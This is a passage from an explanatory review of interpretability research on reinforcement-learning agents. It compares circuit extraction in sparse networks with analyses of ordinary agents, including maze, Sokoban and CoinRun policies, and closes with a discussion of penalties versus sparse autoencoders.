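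The much more encouraging result for attention heads, an overlap of 0.666 between the ten most important heads in each model, came almost entirely from how the program broke ties. It ranked heads by how many of a circuit's connections ran through them, and many heads had the same count. It broke ties by head number, so both lists favoured the same numbers. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028, with the models, circuits and scores unchanged.

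In a separate check, they ablated each of the 1,024 heads in turn and ranked them by how much the error changed. The average overlap was then 0.00585, about what chance would give. That amounts to one shared head in total across the lists for the nine tasks.

This doesn't establish that the dense and sparse models use different methods. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as it is for units, so head 5 in one trained network need not do the same job as head 5 in another. Sheng and Fu traced one example in both models and found that information followed the same broad route through different components. Grouping connections by type partly avoids the numbering problem, but it can put connections with different jobs in the same group.

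Even within one model, the overlap between extractions needs to be compared with a random baseline. Two extractions from the same 75%-sparse model overlapped by about 0.8, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 expected from random lists.

### Removing the bridge components

Sheng and Fu call a component a bridge if it belongs to the circuit for a composed task but not to the circuits for the related simple tasks. In a 75%-sparse model after reinforcement learning, they froze all the bridges at their average activity. For comparison, they also froze samples of other components from the same layers. Each sample had between 2,914 and 5,959 components, fewer than the full set of bridges.

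| Goal | Bridge components | Accuracy before | All bridges frozen | Sample of other components frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 3,726 | 100% | 93% | 1–9% |
| (p or q) and r | 3,080 | 99.5% | 94% | 0–1% |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 20,415 | 99% | 46% | 0% |
| (p and q) and r | 6,675 | 99.5% | 40.5% | 0% |
| (p or q) or r | 20,509 | 97.5% | 29.5% | 0% |

Freezing the bridges left accuracy on the related simple tasks at 99.5% or above, while freezing the other components removed most or all of it.

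The harm to composed tasks is evidence that the bridges contribute to composition, at least for the last three goals. Continued success on the simple tasks is less surprising, because the program chose the simple circuits that still worked with everything outside them ablated, and the bridges are outside them by definition.

Other models gave less consistent results. In a dense model before reinforcement learning, freezing more than 49,000 bridge components in the extracted circuit had no effect on accuracy for "(p and q) or r", so the behaviour didn't need them. In the broader comparison of starting points, even the most compact kind of circuit kept between 51% and 78% of the available components on average. Circuits of that size are too large for a person to read, unlike the 12-node circuit for closing strings.

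The circuits are probably partly specific to the format of the problems. When Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the right simple tasks in the 75%-sparse models, the models retained 92% of their predictions on composed problems. Circuits for the wrong simple tasks still retained 72%, compared with 33% for random components. The models also depended on the format, as fully trained models averaged 96% on familiar problems but less than 3% when the facts had new labels, the goal came first or there were different distractions. A circuit from such a model may explain how the model handles one style of problem, but calling it a circuit for logical proof would be misleading.

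### True of which network?

Ablations in a sparse network can only establish whether an explanation is true of that network. The explanation could still be false of the dense network that the sparse one is meant to represent.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence for the wider claim. Their sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same tokens, with a correlation about as high as between dense models trained from different random starts. Dense models also made the mistake on long lists expected from the sparse circuit. But both results compare behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. The bridges between models (unrelated to Sheng and Fu's bridge components) provide stronger evidence. When a change to a readable unit in the sparse model was transferred through the bridges, the dense model's output changed as expected. This shows that the dense model has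 a matching signal that affects its output, but the steps that produce and use that signal could still differ.

An engineer can avoid the question by deploying the sparse policy itself, which is realistic for an agent as small as the grid actor.

### Testing a claim about an agent's circuit

Before looking for a circuit, a researcher should confirm that the whole policy performs the behaviour. As controls, they should also run the same extraction program on a nonsense version of the task and on a policy with random weights. If the controls also produce small, accurate circuits, a small circuit for the real behaviour is weak evidence of a mechanism.

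The circuit should still produce the behaviour when the other units take resampled values, and when an adversary chooses which of them to ablate. In both tests, any rescaling steps should be fixed at their values in the whole policy. The circuit's units should also respond to the same things as they do in the whole policy. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour more than removing the same number of random units from the same layers, and should leave unrelated behaviours intact.

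Repeating the extraction from different random starts would show which parts of the circuit are stable. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the extraction rule, the permitted loss of accuracy, the method for breaking ties and the amount of overlap expected by chance.

An agent's circuit also has to work over a whole episode. If it chooses the same action as the full policy at 99% of steps, and the disagreements are independent, it will match the policy throughout only about 37% of 100-step episodes. A single different action can also take the agent into situations missing from the recorded observations. Researchers should test the circuit both on recorded observations and while it controls the agent.

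Unfamiliar states are most useful where rival explanations predict different actions. In ordinary Pong, a circuit that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would often choose the same moves. Holding the opponent still would make their predictions differ. The researcher should write down the predicted action before testing the unpruned policy. A faithful explanation has to match what that policy does, including its mistakes, so a circuit that plays well where the policy fails isn't faithful.

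## Comparison with analysing ordinary agents

A penalty that lowers return or multiplies the compute is worth using only if it lets people learn things about an agent that they couldn't learn about an ordinary one, or learn them with much less work. Researchers have already learned a good deal about ordinary agents, and in the best cases they confirmed their findings by intervening on the network.

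### Steering a maze agent through a few channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

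The network is convolutional, so its layers consist of channels, each a grid of units that apply the same weights to different parts of the picture. Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activity of those channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most probable move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position.

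Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability, per step, that the agent took the direct path to the chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.65 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

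### Reading a Sokoban agent's plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a recurrent convolutional agent that plays Sokoban well. They trained small probes on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which the network revised when it had more time to compute.

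To check that the agent acts on these routes, they also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

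| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random probe | Route of a box | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of the same size often worked too, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the squares on the short route. But edits using the trained probes worked much better, especially in the last layer.

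An earlier study of the same kind of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found a plan that predicts the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level because this gives the network more time to compute before the agent commits to a push.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then showed that the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory. In 30 of them, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Another 29 combine several directions, and 21 had no pattern that the researchers could recognise. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved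 by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also cleared random sets of 37 route channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes. Editing the channels that hold the agent's own route worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

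They could then work out from the weights how the network builds a plan. One set of weights extends a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative activity at obstacles travels back along a route and erases it, and where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Multiplying the extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had been trained on ten-by-ten boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other training runs. Their account is at least as detailed as any that researchers have produced for a penalised agent. It also let them predict the effect of a change, much as researchers predicted new mistakes from the bracket-counting circuit.

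However, the architecture of these agents made them somewhat easier to analyse, because a unit's place in its channel in a convolutional network corresponds to a place on the board. The grid agent's actor has no such layout. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

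### Policy Dissection

*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies fully connected networks that control simulated cars and robots. Its method records every unit's activity over a few episodes, along with measurements such as speed and turning rate. It converts each recording into a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, and matches each measurement to the unit with the most similar chart. The method then uses the timing of the two signals to predict whether raising the unit's activity should raise or lower the measurement. A person can then press a key to overwrite the unit's activity.

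The driving agent was trained in light traffic. In heavier traffic with obstacles, it completed 75% of test drives by itself and 95% when a person activated units as needed. People driving without the agent also completed 95%, but they gave input for about 406 steps per drive, compared with fewer than 3 when they assisted the agent. A two-legged robot trained only to move forward did a backflip when the researchers activated the units matched to height, pitch and knee force.

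These results show that the units work well for controlling the agent, but not that anyone understands how it chooses its actions. In the driving test, the five human participants decided when to swerve or slow down. In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues used a four-legged robot trained to follow turning commands. They set the command to zero and had a feedback controller drive the unit for turning instead, and the robot followed a target heading about as precisely as it did with real commands. But a feedback controller keeps correcting errors, so the unit only has to turn the robot in the right direction, even if unevenly, for the test to succeed.

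### Making features readable by varying the training levels

Training can also encourage readable features without any penalty. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train agents to play CoinRun, in which a character must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. They summarised the channels of one layer as a few combined features, some of which detected coins, enemies or buzzsaws.

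They tested this by editing the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, and other failures hardly changed. But making the buzzsaws invisible to an unedited agent raised the figure to 32.2%, so the network had other ways to detect them.

The features were interpretable only in agents trained on many different game levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two researchers then judged how consistently each of eight features picked out the same objects and whether its influence made sense. The table shows the average results.

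| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Their explanation is that an agent trained on few levels can memorise them, but with enough levels memorising stops working and the agent has to recognise the objects that matter. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. They propose that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training situations are varied enough at the relevant level of detail. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged but not how they look, and they found readable features for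 objects but not for simpler visual patterns.

Training on more levels is an attractive way to get a readable agent because it also improves performance on new levels, and every agent completed over 99% of its training levels. It requires varied situations, which are easy to get in a generated game but may not be for a robot or a medical task. The evidence is thin. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

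As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the rating experiment. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) supports one step of the argument. As the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000, the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar levels shrank in every game tested. The paper does not address whether the agents became easier to interpret.

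*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis, is a more informative follow-up to the maze study. It analyses an agent trained on unlimited levels of a game with three keys and a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets at different strengths, whereas the cheese in the maze study had its own channels. Adding a constant to every unit in one layer changed the agent's usual first target from the blue key (93% of the time) to the green key (94%).

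This result limits the diversity hypothesis more than it contradicts it. The layouts varied, but the agent always had to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red, so training put little pressure on it to represent the choice of target separately. Some channels in the first layer did detect particular keys. Diversity may therefore produce readable features only for the parts of the task that vary.

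### What a fair comparison needs

None of this shows whether an analyst would have learned more from penalised versions of the same agents. A fair test would involve training penalised and ordinary agents on the same task, several times each, and matching their returns. Without matched returns, the penalised agent might be easier to understand only because it does less, like the compressed driving policy that rarely overtook. If the penalty lowers return, a wider network might restore it.

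Analysts would need the same time and compute for each agent. They would also need a free choice of tools, because nobody would choose to analyse an ordinary network by reading it connection by connection, and anyone who had to would fail.

The question should also have a known answer, because opinions about readability vary too much. In the CoinRun study, one researcher rated 52.5% of an agent's features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. Researchers could create a known answer by planting a flaw. For example, they could train some agents in a version of a game where a background object indicates the right move, and others in a version where it doesn't. Analysts would then try to identify the agents that depend on the object, without knowing how each was trained. Including agents without the flaw would let researchers count false alarms.

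No published study appears to have compared penalised and ordinary agents this way. Kohler and colleagues have code-based measures that cover trees, programs and small networks, but they did not test sparse training. They named Soligo and colleagues' method as future work.

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) meets some of the requirements, but it compares network designs rather than penalties. Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network, with similar numbers of units, to balance a pendulum and to make a simulated robot run. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the state of the world. Each path through the tree describes a situation the unit responds to, such as "leg raised and moving fast". An earlier human study had found that people understand shorter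 explanations faster, so Wang and colleagues used tree size as a proxy for readability.

In the running task, a network design called a neural circuit policy needed 3.9 paths per unit, compared with 5.7 for a fully connected network. Design can therefore affect readability by this measure even without a penalty. Some scores predicted tree size better than others. A score for how clearly one unit stands out as the best indicator of a situation had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.50 with the size measures. The correlation was below 0.2 for a modularity score, which is high when each unit relates to only one situation. Training on the pendulum normally stopped at a set reward, which roughly equalises return, but training on the running task stopped after a set number of episodes.

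Studies with people have mostly compared networks with other kinds of policy. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), participants predicted a car's acceleration and lane changes from a decision tree, a written paragraph or a neural network. They were faster and more accurate with the tree and the paragraph, and rated both more interpretable than the network. This is unsurprising, since few people can calculate a dense network's output in their heads. A sparse actor with 150 parameters would be a more interesting test.

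*ReShap* (2026) describes a similar test on Atari games. In a second test, people watch clips of an original agent and its readable substitute and rate how much they trust each. Prediction is the better test of understanding, since people may trust an agent just because it plays well.

### Are penalties or better tools the way forward?

One argument for penalties is that manual analysis doesn't scale. Taufeeque and colleagues could examine 96 channels one by one, and still couldn't label about a fifth of them. A large agent has far too many channels to examine this way. Sparse training reduces the amount to examine, as Gao and colleagues showed in language models, but it takes extra compute, which makes it hardest to use on large networks, where it is most needed.

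The opposing argument is that better tools will make penalties unnecessary. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It offers some of the benefits of a sparse network without changing the agent. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied one to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model at 13 points during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Only about ten features changed much, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps.

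To test whether these features mattered, Du and colleagues added them to the model from before reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The early training had mainly taught the model to put answers it could already find into the required format, although longer training also improved its reasoning. Comparing the two scores would have suggested this without looking inside the model, but the intervention identified the features responsible.

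Sparse autoencoders don't always help. In the agent with three keys, they found the same shared patterns that appear in the original channels and no separate feature for each target. The author takes this as evidence that the network represents its targets through shared patterns. If so, training with a penalty might have produced a different policy instead of making this one easier to interpret.

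Which approach is better may depend on what people need to know. Analysis of ordinary agents has been good at finding mechanisms but much worse at showing that no others exist. The maze agent still tracked the cheese through mechanisms that nobody had found, and the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after the edit. Researchers can settle some questions of this kind by checking the connections in a pruned network. If no path of connections leads from an input to the actions, the agent can't depend on that input in any situation. Scrambling the same input in an ordinary agent shows only whether the agent depends on it in the situations tested.
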